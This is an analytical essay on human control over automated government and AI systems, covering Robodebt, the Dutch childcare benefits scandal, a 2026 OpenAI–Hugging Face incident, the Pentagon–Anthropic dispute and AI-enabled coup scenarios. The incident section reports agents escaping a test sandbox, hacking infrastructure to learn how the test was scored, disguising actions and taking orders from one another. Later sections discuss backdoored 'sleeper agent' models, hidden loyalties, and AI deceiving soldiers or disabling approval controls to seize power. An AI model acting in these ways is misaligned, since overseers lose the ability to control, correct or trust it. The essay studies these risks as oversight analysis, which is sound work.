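The Dutch tax authority pays part of working parents' childcare costs in advance and settles the account after the year ends. For years it read the law to mean that parents who could not prove they had paid their full share of the costs were entitled to nothing. If childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parents could document only €1,500 of their €2,000 share, the authority could demand the whole €10,000 back. A proportionate rule would have reduced the benefit somewhat. The authority also refused payment plans to many parents whom it classed as having acted deliberately or with gross negligence.

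In 2013, news reports about Bulgarian gangs claiming Dutch benefits increased the pressure to be strict. The tax authority began using a risk classification model that year. The model was trained on applications that officials had marked correct or incorrect, and it gave each new application a score between 0 and 1. Officials checked the applications with the highest scores, but could not see the reasons for those scores. One factor was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. The Dutch Data Protection Authority ruled in July 2020 that using this factor was unlawful and discriminatory, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million.

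The model affected whom officials investigated, while the law and the officials determined what families had to repay. Some of the best-known victims came to the authority's attention through the childminding agency they used, and would have been ruined even without the model. In 2014 an anti-fraud team suspected an agency in Eindhoven and stopped the benefits of about 300 families who used it, without establishing that each family had done anything wrong.

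Eva González Pérez, a lawyer whose husband ran the agency, took up the parents' cases. In March 2017 Sandra Palmen, a lawyer inside the tax authority, advised that it had acted wrongly and should compensate the parents, but her managers did not follow the advice. The National Ombudsman called for compensation that August. Two members of parliament, Pieter Omtzigt from a governing party and Renske Leijten from the opposition, kept asking questions, and reporters at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws uncovered much of what the authority had not disclosed.

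The Council of State, the highest court for such disputes, had upheld the all-or-nothing rule for years and abandoned it only in October 2019. A junior finance minister resigned that December. A year later a parliamentary committee published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed officials, ministers, parliament itself and the courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned on 15 January 2021. An election was already due that March, and Rutte's party won it, so he stayed in office. The state promised each recognised victim at least €30,000. Early estimates were that about 26,000 parents had been affected, but by 2025 the state had recognised more than 40,000.

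### Why correction took so long

In both countries, a government lawyer saw the problem years before the government backed down. The lawyers could advise their managers but not make them act. Ministers had reasons not to look closely, since Australia's Robodebt scheme was expected to save money and Dutch politicians wanted to appear tough on fraud.

The right to appeal did not protect people reliably either. Australian tribunals often applied the law correctly, but their decisions did not bind the whole scheme. The Dutch court's rulings did bind the tax authority, but the court misinterpreted the law. The press and parliament did more than appeals in the Netherlands, as did a court case in Australia that years of complaints and reporting had helped to bring about. Progress came when someone outside the department could obtain its documents or force it to defend the whole method. Amato's lawyers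 did both, and they needed only the money to run a case and a client with a wrong debt to start.

Robodebt was only partly a case of unchecked delegation. The verification gap that troubled Chinese emperors was small, because anyone with one person's payslips and a calculator could have found the error. It was harder for ministers to verify what their own officials told them about the law. Dutch case officers were closer to the emperors' position, since they had a score without the reasons for it. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (Engin, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) makes a related point about regulators, who may order a company to make its system transparent but be unable to tell whether it has.

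Neither system had goals of its own or any way to resist. The other supports of authority also held, since both states kept control of their police and revenue and nobody disputed who could give orders. The harm came from governments using their authority badly, and human institutions eventually corrected them.

### A survey on handing tasks to AI

A system that worked well might be harder to reverse, because fewer people like Amato would have reason to challenge it. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, call this danger "failure by success". In their account, AI first makes services faster and cheaper, so governments use more of it. Officials who know how to do the work then leave, and the government can take the task back only with great difficulty. They also draw on an older idea about delegation, that an agent much more competent than the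 principal becomes difficult to monitor or overrule.

They tested how people react to this prospect in an experiment with 1,201 people in Britain. Each person read three short descriptions of government work, covering taxes, welfare benefits and risk assessment for bail decisions. The version they saw was random. One version described humans doing the work, as they do now, and another described AI doing it with clear advantages. Three more versions described the same advantages but added a paragraph about a drawback: the government could no longer manage without AI, people could not effectively challenge its decisions, or nobody could see how it reached them.

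The version with only benefits raised average trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71. But it also increased people's sense that they were losing control, by 0.36 points on a scale of 1 to 7. The three drawbacks had much larger effects:

| Version | Average sense of lost control |
|---|---|
| Humans do the work | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | About 4.50 |
| AI, with dependence | 5.43 |
| AI, hard to challenge | 5.36 |
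| AI, hard to understand | 5.43 |

The share of people who felt a lack of control was 45.4% when humans did the work and 81.6% when people read about dependence. All three drawbacks also lowered trust below its level in the human version, even though people had read about the benefits. Between 66% and 71% then wanted the government to use less AI.

Wuttke and colleagues treat these readers, plausibly, as a preview of a public that has learned more about AI. But the experiment measured answers given minutes after reading a hypothetical story. It also had no version in which human officials were secretive or impossible to challenge, as Dutch parents found them to be, and such a version might have lowered trust just as much. The experiment shows that people dislike dependence when someone points it out, but not whether governments are becoming dependent. If they are, it is a little worrying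 that people who read only about the advantages trusted the government more.

### What AI decides in government now

Official counts show that AI use is spreading quickly, but they give little indication of how much power it has. The US Government Accountability Office reported in July 2025 that AI uses at eleven federal agencies had risen from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024, and generative AI uses from 32 to 282. In Britain, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 public bodies in 2023 and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for one or two purposes. These figures count a tool that summarises meetings the same way as one that helps decide who gets a benefit. They also probably understate current use, because they predate the systems that can now carry out a day's work unaided.

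Albania has gone furthest in nominally giving an AI system government authority. In September 2025 Prime Minister Edi Rama presented Diella, an AI assistant from the government's online services portal, as the minister responsible for public procurement. He said it would eventually make public tenders free of corruption. The presidential decree on the new cabinet made Rama himself responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella received no legal authority. It can answer questions, help people obtain documents and process information about tenders, but a human official must take responsibility for any contract the state awards. In December 2025 prosecutors placed the head of the agency that built Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders. Whatever the outcome of that case, companies bidding for contracts still have reason to care who configures the software.

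### Could the agencies manage without it?

Australia could stop Robodebt without interrupting anyone's benefits because the system only claimed money back. Centrelink also still had the legal power to ask employers for payslips, and staff who knew how to use that power, as it showed when Amato sued. At the old rate of 20,000 reviews a year, staff would have needed 39 years to do the 783,000 that the department had planned for a single year. Stopping the scheme put the promised savings at risk, which was a reason to continue it, but the state could function without those reviews.

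The Dutch tax authority likewise dropped its risk model and went on paying benefits. Replacing the benefit system has been much harder. Successive governments promised to pay most of the cost directly to childcare providers, so that parents would no longer face large repayment demands. They then postponed the change, most recently to 2029. Families relied on the payments, so the old system had to keep running until a new one was ready.

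Generative AI could create this kind of dependence gradually. In late 2024 the British government gave 20,000 civil servants an AI assistant from Microsoft, and they estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day. If that is accurate, it saved about 6% of a 7-hour-24-minute working day, equivalent to the work of nearly 1,200 full-time staff. If the government keeps all its staff, it can cancel the contract and lose only the time saved. If it cuts that many jobs, cancelling would also mean hiring and training replacements or letting work pile up.

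For a benefits office the margin could be much smaller. Suppose an office receives a million applications a year, and each takes a person half an hour. That is 500,000 hours of work, or about 330 staff at 1,500 hours each. If the office automates the work and keeps only 50 people to handle appeals, they can process just 15% of applications when the system fails or a court bans it. A judge who found the system unlawful might then hesitate to stop it, because most applicants would get nothing. The office could test for this by switching the system off for a few days each year and counting how many people it still paid.

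## The OpenAI and Hugging Face incident of 2026: machine capability with human institutions in place

The AI agents that OpenAI had to stop in July 2026 were far more capable than the systems in Australia and the Netherlands. Nobody depended on them, so OpenAI could have switched them off without interrupting anyone's benefits. During tests of their hacking skills, the agents left their test environment without permission and broke into parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI began stopping the tests within six hours of the alert that finally made it act, but some of its staff had first seen signs of trouble almost eight weeks earlier.

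The agents were trying to pass a test, and many of them had tasks that were probably impossible. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), its models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed with each other came from those 198. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) concludes that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test was scored. The agents thought the scoring would check how they had reached their answers, but OpenAI's version of the test did not check this, so the break-in could not have helped them.

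### Who noticed, and when

The technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August gives most of these dates:

| Date | What people noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent exchanging messages and reaching the internet against the rules | The leaders who later handled the problem did not learn what was going on |
| 27 June | An alert led responders to the test and to the agents' messages | On-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop |
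| 5 July | An internal service had failed, and staff found that agents had taken control of it | OpenAI repaired the service and resumed testing on 7 July |
| 13 July | Hugging Face had found intruders in its systems | It cut off their access, and announced the break-in on 16 July |
| 17 July | OpenAI learned of the break-in at Hugging Face | It asked, as a customer, whether its own data was safe |
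| 19 July | Another alert pointed to the test | OpenAI began stopping the agents |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in | It told Hugging Face, and told the public the next day |

On 17 July, OpenAI was asking another company about a break-in its own agents had carried out, while agents were still working their way into OpenAI's network.

The best chance to prevent all this came on 27 June. The responders already knew that agents were using an internal service to exchange messages, but by OpenAI's account its staff did not yet understand what that meant for containment. Eight days later, the leaders dealing with the failed service still did not know how much the agents were communicating. Nobody at OpenAI seems to have held reports back on purpose, as the Tang eunuchs did, but the information still did not reach the people who could have ended the tests.

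OpenAI also had monitors that read the agents' written reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate may be optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring with hindsight.

### Whether the order to stop worked

The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and OpenAI began stopping the tests at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator control of one of its research clusters. Staff then blocked the test from running and deleted 22 administrator accounts that agents had created. By 23 July they reported having shut down everything involving that family of research models. They later found one more version, with little traffic, and shut it down on 29 July. The shutdown therefore took ten days, apparently because OpenAI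 didn't know where every version was running. It is unknown whether the agents would have resisted if they had known the order was coming.

Nobody disputed OpenAI's right to give that order. A developer's authority over a model rests on owning the files that make it up, controlling the computers it runs on, and having staff who carry out instructions. Hugging Face had authority only over its own servers. It could lock the agents out and ask a cloud provider to do the same, but it could not end the tests. If someone had been running the same model on computers OpenAI did not control, the order would not have stopped that copy.

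The biggest drop in the agents' activity may have happened without anyone deciding to stop them. At about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, many of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all eleven the investigators had identified as the attack's main coordinators. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended them, but don't know what it was. By the time Hugging Face locked the agents out the next day, the attack was already winding down.

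### What outsiders could check

Wijk and Cotra work for METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They spent six days at OpenAI. They took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI chose the period they would investigate, 26 June to 13 July, and could remove non-public information from their report. They say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except what they note in the text.

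Their remit left out the warnings in May, the attack on OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, and how well OpenAI's safeguards and response had worked. The public therefore has to rely mostly on OpenAI to learn who could have stopped the agents and why they didn't. OpenAI's first statement, on 21 July, did not mention the warnings of May and June, but the August report did. OpenAI deserves some credit for disclosing them, since the later account makes the company look worse.

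The investigators had about 1,300 records of agents' reasoning and actions, many of them millions of words or word-fragments long. They could not read them all, so they had GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's best public model at the time, analyze them. The same model had powered about 5% of the agents in the attack. It made mistakes, often adopted the point of view of the agent it was reading about, and could have misled the investigators without their noticing, although they found no specific case of this. About 7% of the records contained actions that agents had disguised. All the disguised actions the investigators found were small experiments, but these records were still harder to verify than any single memorial sent to a Chinese emperor, because the agents could alter the evidence and people needed another AI system to read it.

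### Orders among the agents

OpenAI meant the agents to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. The conspirators of 1250 had known each other for years, whereas these agents began cooperating within hours. One of them sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active. Some agents ran experiments that would probably ruin their own chances on the test, because the results might help the others.

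The agents also came to accept orders from each other. One hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems until another wrote "GO" and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent took this as authorisation, though the second had no more right to give it than the first. After one agent accidentally impersonated another, some began adding cryptographic signatures to important messages. These signatures served much the same purpose as the stamps Brecht took from the Chancellery.

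Agents overwrote each other's work and ignored requests to wait, and a few refused to take part because they judged the attack unethical. Still, the agents coordinated a good deal without anyone planning for it, and AI systems would need to coordinate to displace people. OpenAI thinks the tendency to coordinate came from training its models to work in teams.

### The six breakdowns

| Breakdown | July 2026 | Why |
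|---|---|---|
| Elite dependence | Absent for the research model, unknown for public ones | Only a few staff used the research model, and OpenAI could do without it |
| Unchecked delegation | Partial | OpenAI left agents running for days without knowing what they were doing |
| Loss of coercive monopoly | Absent | Agents briefly controlled some computers, but no armed people or weapons |
| Fiscal breakdown | Absent | OpenAI still controlled the money and computing power that the agents needed |
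| Command crisis | Partial | OpenAI's right to command was clear, but its rules on who could stop a test were not, and agents took orders from each other |
| Loss of fallback | Absent | OpenAI's products kept working after it shut the research model down |

By the definition used here, the incident was an accident, because OpenAI kept both the right and the ability to end it. The company locked away the research model, which its customers did not use, and kept selling GPT-5.6 Sol. It had a reasonable argument for continuing those sales, because in a later experiment the tendency to break into infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the instructions and software used in ChatGPT. Even so, the incident did not test whether OpenAI could withdraw a model that millions of people relied on.

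### What the company and governments changed

The incident led OpenAI to pause much of its model development for two weeks, as Seetharaman reported for Reuters. OpenAI held back a larger training run until 28 August while it raised its safety and security standards. The delay put OpenAI at a disadvantage because its rivals did not have to wait. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic insisted its safeguards were good enough that it did not need to slow down, as both companies prepared to go public.

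OpenAI also now requires staff to pause any activity that triggers one of the most severe alerts, unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. This makes pausing the default, whereas on 27 June the test continued because nobody saw enough reason to stop it. OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor finding a problem, so they should pause the activity or rule out a real problem within about an hour of detection if the process works as planned.

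In November OpenAI announced Control Room, which its *Safety* page describes as a way to track and stop AI workloads. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), the company can now stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order, and its system automatically halts the work if it detects that a model in training has reached the internet. The automatic halt might have helped in May, but a faster stop would not have helped in June, when the staff on duty had the power to stop the work and decided not to use it.

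Lawmakers and researchers also wanted outside checks. By August, members of the US Congress were increasing their efforts to introduce an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), from Rep. Lieu's office. METR called for companies to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* adds that METR had already documented dozens of other cases across all the major AI companies. In October, OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* asked governments to require AI developers to secure their systems.

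### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI used its authority over a model again in September, this time before anything had gone wrong outside the company. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the company confirmed on 28 September that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to launch in October. In a statement quoted in *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (IANS, 2026), Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on "staying within scope and authorisation" and on how it told users about its work. *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that it did worse than its predecessor in tests of both.

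These were much the same faults that had caused trouble in July, and OpenAI cancelled a product launch because of them. But it could still sell GPT-6 Astra, which it had released earlier that month. Cancelling an update is also easier than withdrawing a model that customers have already built into their work.

The decision depended on the tests catching the problem. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), its safety report on the earlier model, warns that finding no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in every setting, and that readers should consider evidence that the model can recognise tests. A developer with full authority to reject a dangerous model may still release it because it behaved well during testing.

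### Erosion or containment

Fortunato (2026), in *Nobody Will Pull The Trigger When Humanity Loses Control Of AI*, sees the incident as a sign of how people could lose control gradually. Each decision to give agents another task or tool may be sensible, but together these decisions can leave people with formal authority but little effective control. He also criticises European regulators for examining one model at a time, much as they examined individual banks before the financial crisis.

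Parts of the July case fit this well. OpenAI had a good reason for each choice it made. It let the agents use a shared service because they needed software, removed some safeguards to measure what the models could do, and restarted the tests because it thought it had fixed the fault. But OpenAI then took back some of the freedom it had given the agents, which is hard to reconcile with a steady loss of control.

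The facts also support a more reassuring reading. Hugging Face stopped the activity on its own systems before it knew whose agents were responsible. No human official, soldier or bank took orders from the agents, and OpenAI shut them down once it decided to. This reading seems to better describe who was in charge in July, while Fortunato's account better explains why they took so long to act. Even OpenAI calls the incident a "warning shot". In *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November), OpenAI's leaders argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they evidently don't expect an off switch to be enough.

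Better records could help decide between the two readings. The order to stop came 22 days after the alert of 27 June. Companies could publish that interval for every serious incident. The case for containment would be stronger if the interval shrank as models improved, and weaker if outsiders kept finding problems before the developers did. The new 30-minute rule should also produce a list of alerts that staff decided to ignore. An independent auditor could check a random sample to see whether staff were becoming too willing to let agents carry on.

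A company could also run the benefits office's switch-off test, without warning, on a model its own engineers use all day. This would show how soon managers asked for the model back, whereas stopping a research prototype in 35 seconds mainly tests whether the switch works.

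## The US military and its AI suppliers, 2026: who controls force that depends on software

In March 2026 the Pentagon gave its staff 180 days to remove Claude, an AI model it had used since 2024, from all military systems. The model had performed well, but the Pentagon had fallen out with Anthropic, Claude's maker, over who decides what the military may use it for. OpenAI had been able to shut down its research model in July without disrupting anyone's work, but the Pentagon was removing software its staff already used in military operations.

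### Two restrictions

The fullest public account is *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which relies mostly on undisputed facts. (The Trump administration calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.) Anthropic had top-secret clearance, a contract worth up to $200 million and special versions of Claude for national security work. Its terms let the military use Claude to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out offensive cyber operations. They prohibited using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which machines select and attack people without a human decision.

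In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of them but kept the two on surveillance and autonomous killing. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that existing law had not anticipated AI surveillance and that Claude was not reliable enough to kill autonomously. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every AI contract.

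Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said the department had other suppliers, who would never have a veto over it. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept his terms. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, a category Congress had created with hostile sabotage in mind. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, which could in theory have let the president compel the use of Claude on the government's terms, according to the law firm Willkie's *Anthropic Designated a Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The judge in California later pointed out that Hegseth had threatened to treat the company both as a danger to national security and as essential.

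Amodei refused on 26 February. He accepted that the department, not private companies, makes military decisions, but said Anthropic could not "in good conscience" provide what the department wanted. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave agencies such as the Pentagon six months to phase it out. Hegseth accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". He also banned military contractors from doing any business with Anthropic.

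### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. In California, Judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and both bans on 26 March. In August she ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticising it in public.

The Pentagon first warned that Anthropic might switch Claude off or alter it during a military operation. The evidence showed that the company could not access, change or shut down a model once the military had installed it, and could not see what the military asked it to do. The government then argued that Anthropic might sabotage a future version. Lin doubted that officials believed this. On 2 March the Pentagon's chief negotiator had written a memo calling Anthropic hostile, and two days later had emailed Amodei to say they were "very close" to a deal.

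The other case went to the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, which in April refused to suspend the second designation while the country was at war. The court weighed the "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains vital technology, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. On 25 September it upheld the designation 2–1. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes Judge Gregory Katsas on the danger of "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" during important operations. At the May hearing, the dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, had called the Pentagon's actions "spectacular overreach", as Whitford (2026) reported for the news service MLex.

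The two courts applied different laws and also seem to have wanted different amounts of evidence. Lin looked for a reason to think Anthropic would sabotage its model and found none. According to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*, Katsas and another judge suggested that unpredictable AI from a supplier the government did not trust was risky enough. An officer who had to depend on Claude in battle might share that concern. But the government conceded in California that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody fully understands. Unpredictability therefore cannot explain why the Pentagon excluded only Anthropic, which leaves the government's distrust of the company as the explanation.

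On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Anthropic argues that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. On 20 November, Morse (2026) wrote in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court would probably agree to a rehearing. Unless the court has since acted, as of December 2026 the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' military work, while Lin's ruling protects Anthropic's business with civilian agencies and its non-military business with contractors.

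### Who depended on whom

The Pentagon had other suppliers, whereas the nawabs of Bengal had no other army to turn to once they depended on the East India Company. In June and July 2025 the Pentagon had signed similar contracts with OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. OpenAI announced a new deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break with Anthropic. Amodei told his staff that the safeguards in that deal were "safety theater", but he was not a neutral judge of a competitor.

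Removing Claude took longer than finding a replacement. Treasury staff lost access within a week, but the military had 180 days, until 1 September, to stop using it. Huamani (2026) reported in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* on 25 September that the appeals ruling let the Pentagon "continue to remove" Claude, so the removal was apparently unfinished. The lawsuits may have slowed it, although Lin's order left the Pentagon free to change suppliers.

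The government could replace Claude in most jobs, but it evidently did not want to lose access to the best models. In April Anthropic gave officials access to Mythos, a new model that it was offering for cyber defence. The National Security Agency, which is part of the Defense Department, had begun using it, according to news reports that Lin cited.

Anthropic kept its two restrictions, and the government never used the Defense Production Act. But the company needed a court to limit the damage. It estimated that the full measures would cut its defence-related revenue by 50% to 100% and its total 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. More than a hundred business customers contacted it with concerns about the designation. A smaller company might have given in before a court could intervene.

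Anthropic also had little power over models it had already delivered. Its restrictions were promises in a contract, and it could not see whether the military kept them. By contrast, in 2022 Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his company's Starlink satellite internet around Sevastopol for a naval drone attack. He could refuse because the company operated the satellites itself, and a supplier that runs a service can stop it during a war. Once a supplier has handed over a finished model, it can do little more than refuse to supply the next one, though this gives it some leverage because models soon become outdated.

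Of the six breakdowns, only elite dependence clearly appeared, and only in part. The military could fall back on other suppliers. The government controlled its money and armed forces, and nobody disputed who commanded those forces. It is hard to judge from public evidence whether commanders check the work they give to AI.

The America First Policy Institute, a think tank that backed the government in court, argues against Anthropic's position on democratic grounds. It says officials accountable to the president and the public must make decisions about war, and that a supplier able to withhold technology creates a risk even if it intends no sabotage. Voters did not choose Amodei, and a company with different values might use the same power for worse ends. But officials can also turn the military against the public, and someone outside the chain of command would then need to be able to refuse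 to help.

### How people could use AI to seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, examines how people could use AI to seize power, most likely heads of state, military officials or the leaders of AI companies. Today even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, and some of them may refuse to help. The report describes three ways in which AI much more advanced than that of early 2025 could remove this obstacle.

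Leaders could replace staff with AI systems loyal only to them. In one of the report's scenarios, an army facing a powerful rival hurries to buy robot soldiers. The developers train the robots to obey both the law and the head of state but don't make clear which comes first. Some of the robots will then follow the head of state's illegal orders, even if nobody has hidden anything.

AI systems could also have hidden loyalties. The head of an AI company might replace its engineers with obedient AI and instruct that AI to make the next generation secretly loyal to him. Each generation could then build the same loyalty into the next, until military systems had it too. There is some evidence that hidden behaviour can survive training. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it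 gave the year as 2024, and standard safety training did not reliably remove this behaviour. But the trigger was simple, and a loyalty that guided a system throughout a coup would probably be harder to build and to hide.

The third danger is that a few people get exclusive access to the most capable AI. The report estimates that by 2030 one project might run 1 to 10 billion copies of a system that matches a human worker. Each could work five times as many hours as a person, so together they would equal 5 to 50 billion workers. This assumes AI uses computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which may be far too optimistic. Even if the estimate is a thousand times too high, the project would have the equivalent of at least 5 million workers, more than the number of people in the US armed forces. The AI copies could plan a coup, design weapons or hack robots the army already owned.

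The report also draws on past coups, in which a few battalions have sometimes been enough, provided they could keep the rest of the army from intervening. Singh's study of coups suggests this is because officers tend to side with whoever looks certain to win. A usurper with loyal robots would not have to recruit the first battalions, but he would still need the other units to stand aside. No coup has yet relied on robots, so it is hard to know if they would. Officers might give up quickly against robots that cannot change sides, or they might fight harder because a ruler with such robots would soon have no use for them.

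To prevent such coups, the report recommends training AI systems to obey the law and refuse to help with a coup, and having independent teams test them for hidden loyalties. Security inside AI companies should be strong enough to stop even senior executives from tampering with a model. Several outside organisations should have access to the best systems. Governments should buy military AI from several suppliers and make sure no one person directs enough of it to stage a coup.

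Forethought also wants government contracts to include rules against coups. Anthropic's experience suggests that such terms are weak protection against a determined government, which can demand different ones or find another supplier. Forethought accepts that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards, and it puts more trust in terms that the technology itself enforces. But Katsas worried about models that refuse some orders. The Centers for Disease Control had a mild version of this problem in 2025, when the ordinary commercial Claude refused some of its requests until Anthropic helped to fix it. A robot trained to refuse an order to arrest the legislature might also refuse a lawful order that it misunderstood. Testing can make such mistakes rarer, but commanders would have to accept some of them to get the protection.

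### What an AI usurper would need

Forethought mentions one way a human coup could lead to rule by AI. A group might seize power using AI systems that only pretend to share its goals, and those systems might later take power from the group. Armed forces would have to change in several respects before an AI system could take power this way or without human plotters.

For AI systems to displace human authority over the US military, its weapons would have to act without human consent. If a drone finds targets but cannot fire until a soldier approves, an AI system would have to deceive the soldier or disable the control that requires approval. Deception may be easier, for example by labelling a friendly convoy as an enemy one. But deception probably could not keep hundreds of soldiers firing at their own side for long.

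One system, or copies of it working together, would also have to control many units. A thousand armed drones acting independently could kill many people but could not hold a capital city. The agents in OpenAI's tests began cooperating within hours, so coordination might arise without anyone planning it, though those agents controlled computers, not weapons.

Finally, every independent force would have to be unable to intervene. Such forces include soldiers whose weapons work without the network and people who could cut off the machines' fuel, ammunition or electricity. If any of them could still intervene, the AI system would have to defeat them or persuade them to stay out, much as a human plotter would.

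These changes would help a human usurper just as much. An AI takeover would differ from a human one in whether anyone could still redirect the weapons afterwards, and commanders might not find out until they tried.

### How far armed forces have gone

US policy already permits autonomous weapons. The Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, revised in January 2023, requires that these weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't require a person to approve each attack. Senior officials must review most weapons that select and attack targets by themselves, once before development and again before the military uses them. Anthropic's restriction was stricter than this policy, so the demand for "all lawful uses" covered uses that the restriction prohibited.

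For decades, some weapons have been able to fire without a person approving each shot. The Phalanx gun on warships can shoot down incoming missiles automatically because a sailor might react too slowly. In Ukraine, some drones lock onto a target that an operator has chosen and fly the last stretch on their own if jamming cuts the radio link. In both cases people still decide where to use the weapon and, broadly, against what.

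During the 2026 war with Iran, the US military confirmed that it was using AI but said that humans made the final decisions, according to Fox News' *US military confirms use of 'advanced AI tools' in Iran conflict*. How much control this gives them depends on how closely they check the AI's output. In 2024, Israeli intelligence officers told +972 Magazine about Lavender, a system that marked people in Gaza as suspected militants. One said he had spent about 20 seconds on each person before approving an attack. The Israeli military denied that it used AI to identify militants and said that analysts made independent checks.

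In November 2024 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit chose three companies to develop software for coordinating hundreds or thousands of drones and other uncrewed vehicles. The software is meant to let a few people direct many machines, but it would also give a good deal of power to anyone who compromised it.

The United States is far from relying on AI for all its military force. It has about 1.3 million people on active duty, and state governors normally command the National Guard. Humans still decide whether to use nuclear weapons, and in November 2024 President Joe Biden and President Xi Jinping of China agreed that they should continue to. An AI system that gained control of every networked drone would still have to contend with all these people.

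### Rival forces and several suppliers

Many people find an AI takeover unlikely because control over force is divided. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's drones. A hidden loyalty in one company's software would affect at most a quarter of them, and the army could use the rest to fight back. This is a good reason to buy from several suppliers, which also makes it harder for any one of them to dictate terms to the state.

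However, one company's quarter of an army is much more than a few battalions. The other three quarters help only if their commanders notice the attack in time and can act together. The shah of Iran kept his service chiefs apart to prevent a coup, and they failed to coordinate to save his government. Separate suppliers may also share a data centre or a command network, so one intrusion reaches them all. If all four companies train their drones to follow the president's orders even when they are illegal, dividing the contract gives no protection against the president.

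Control of military force is also divided among rival countries, so an AI system that took over one army would not command the others. Foreign armies could limit its conquests abroad, but they would be less likely to rescue the country it had taken over, especially if that country had nuclear weapons.

Having several suppliers also makes it easier for a government to replace one that refuses. The Pentagon had a new deal with OpenAI by the day after Anthropic refused, whereas the shah of Iran had no other army to call on when his soldiers disobeyed in 1978 and 1979. Suppliers would restrain a government much more if most of the leading companies refused the same thing together. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) lists employees of Anthropic's competitors OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, among those who filed briefs supporting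 it, though filing a brief is much easier than refusing to do the work.

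## Whether AI would end rulers' dependence on human cooperation

The Pentagon could replace Anthropic quickly, but it could not have replaced its soldiers, or the taxpayers who pay them, so easily. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that states serve their people largely because they need them as soldiers and taxpayers. If AI does the work instead, people could lose their influence over the state without a coup, a war or a malfunction.

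### Why states serve their people

The argument starts from the claim that economies, cultures and states broadly give people what they want, though far from perfectly. People steer these systems partly on purpose, by voting or choosing what to buy. Kulveit and colleagues think people may have even more influence, though less visibly, because these systems stop working if people stop taking part. A government that wants tax revenue needs people with skills and jobs, so it has a reason to build schools. It can't mistreat its soldiers' families too badly, because the soldiers might turn on it or let others overthrow it.

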